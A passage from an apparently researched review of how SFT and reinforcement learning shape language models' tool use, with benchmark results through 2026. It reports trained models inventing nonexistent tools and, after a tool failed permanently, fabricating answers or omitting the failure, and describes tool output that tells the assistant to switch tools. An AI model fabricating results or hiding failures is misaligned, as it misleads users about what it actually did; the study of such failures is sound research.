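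In the table, RL seems clearly better than ordinary SFT, but not clearly better than every kind of SFT. SFT's bad reputation may therefore come partly from how developers usually run it, though this study tested only the Qwen3 family.

Both SFT and RL can damage skills that the training examples don't exercise. SFT on Glaive, which has no examples that require several calls at once, cut Qwen3-1.7B's score on xLAM from 68.1% to 43.5%, while RL on the same data raised it from 68.1% to 72.8%. But RL on ToolACE cut Qwen3-4B's xLAM score from 76.6% to 41.4%, while SFT left it almost unchanged. Mixing the three datasets was safer, and SFT on the mixture came, on average, within five points of the best specialised models on each test.

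SFT before RL probably helps more on longer tasks. Adding SFT first made *ToolRL*'s 7B model worse and made no real difference in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, but both studies trained on one step at a time. On *EnvFactory*'s longer tasks, Qwen3-4B reached 41.4% on multi-turn BFCL with RL alone, 44.3% with SFT alone and 48.5% with both. Without SFT, a model may succeed at long tasks too rarely for RL to have much to reinforce. The combined run also had more training data, which may explain part of the gain.

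RL can undo what a model learned by imitation. *PRIOR* (2026) compared three SFT sets with different numbers of tool calls per example. During RL, the model trained on examples with the most calls almost stopped making them, while the model trained on examples with the fewest made more. The examples with the most calls contained much less reasoning before each call, so that model may have learned to call tools without learning when a call was useful. Filtering the examples by this reasoning improved accuracy after RL.

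### When the tools change or fail

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on simple map searches and calculations. When they then replaced the tools' names with random codes, or kept a familiar name but added a description that forbade using the tool, the SFT model made many more wrong calls than the RL model. This fits the earlier finding that RL on a single schema carried over to equivalent schemas better than SFT did.

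The SFT model also tended to ignore what the tools returned. For example, if `search_flights` returned a message that it was obsolete and that the assistant should use `fare_query`, a model like this would continue as if the search had worked. The RL model usually followed such instructions. Both models did badly when the order of two dependent tools was reversed.

Neither model was good at declining to answer when a necessary tool failed permanently and there was no alternative. The SFT model answered without mentioning the failure. The RL model usually wrote that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer. Its training had rewarded final answers and included no impossible tasks, so it had never been rewarded for refusing.

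Better examples removed much of SFT's disadvantage. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the SFT examples to include renamed tools, unexpected feedback and failures that called for a refusal. The model then refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. It hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, because its accuracy stayed within ten points of its normal level on three difficult tests, one each for changed tools, redirections and reversed dependencies. Before the change, it had lost 28 to 50 points on these tests. The tasks were small and artificial, but the results suggest that the contents of the examples can matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

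RL can also improve a model's choice of tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that RL after SFT reduced an agent's use of a general command line from 22.6% to 13.9% of its calls, in favour of tools designed for the task. The agent also got better at recovering from errors, but this remained its weakest skill.

### Does tool training harm ordinary language ability?

Training a model to use tools can make it worse at following instructions, but the damage doesn't seem inevitable. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools. The model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as a length limit, fell from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a test of more complex instructions fell from 60.8% to 59.4%.

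In *FunReason*, ordinary SFT on tool calls did far more damage to the 7B model's programming ability. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a similar contrast in a 3B model trained on science questions, which learned the new task faster with SFT but kept more of its earlier abilities with RL. However, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that SFT causes little forgetting at low learning rates, which make each update smaller. The last two studies didn't train models on tools. None of these tests measures how well a model writes ordinary prose, so a loss of style or clarity could have gone unnoticed.

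### Stronger reasoning and invented tools

The same training had a much larger side effect. Yin and colleagues wrote requests that only one particular tool could answer, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and then withheld that tool. A response failed if it invented a tool or used an unsuitable one. The table compares RL with and without written reasoning:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Fails with no tools on offer | Fails with only an unsuitable tool | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
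|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

RL on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the failure rates. Turning on the thinking mode of existing models raised them too, but by less. When no tools were available, Qwen3-32B failed 5.1% of the time with thinking off and 8.8% with it on.

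Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than RL itself. But the version without reasoning also learned much less, as its reward shows, so it may have invented fewer tools partly because training had changed it less.

Reasoning combined with RL doesn't always have this effect. In *ToolRL*, models also wrote out their reasoning first, and Qwen2.5-3B's score for recognising that no tool fits rose from 56.0% to 84.9%. The training data included requests that the model should answer directly, so it could earn a reward without calling a tool. The tests differ, but one plausible explanation is that RL strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and reasoning makes the model better at finding that behaviour. If every training task has a suitable tool, the rewards do little to teach a model to recognise when none fits.

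### The strongest models in late 2026

Scores on MCP-Atlas show how quickly tool use has improved. The test has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. According to Scale AI, which runs it, a language model compares each final answer with a list of claims that a correct answer should contain. The first three scores below come from Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, and the others from CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026), which collected the developers' own figures in June:

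| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% |

The order of the top models means little because each company used its own harness. Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points lower when GLM's developer tested it than when Anthropic did. But the rise from GPT-4o is far too large for differences in harness to explain. These scores also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

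Models are also very capable with a single general tool. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models work through a command line. Other Claude models took over when it refused a task, and without this fallback the score would have been 79.0%.

Conversations are still much harder. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, a vague first request followed by two related ones. In one dialogue, the user asks when a big game is on, and the assistant has to find out which sport, team and month the user means. The highest score was 69.6% on individual requests and 39.8% on whole dialogues, which counted as successes only if all three requests succeeded. If each request had an independent 69.6% chance of success, all three would succeed about 34% of the time, so much of the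 gap comes from having to succeed three times. Every model also did worse on the later requests than on the first. A language model judged the results and made up some of the tools' responses, so the test itself may account for part of the failure rate.

Long professional tasks also remain difficult. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 49.6% of APEX-Agents tasks on the first attempt and Fable 5 completed 45.0%. These tasks also require professional knowledge and judgement, so the failures can't all be attributed to tool use.

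For the strongest models, writing a valid call is now largely solved where strict mode covers the schema, and they rarely have trouble choosing one clearly described tool and giving it the right values. They also coordinate several tools much better than they did in 2025. They still have difficulty with vague requests, carrying values from one result into the next call, and deciding when to ask, refuse or stop. Rewarding finished tasks teaches those decisions only if the training tasks include some where asking or refusing is correct.
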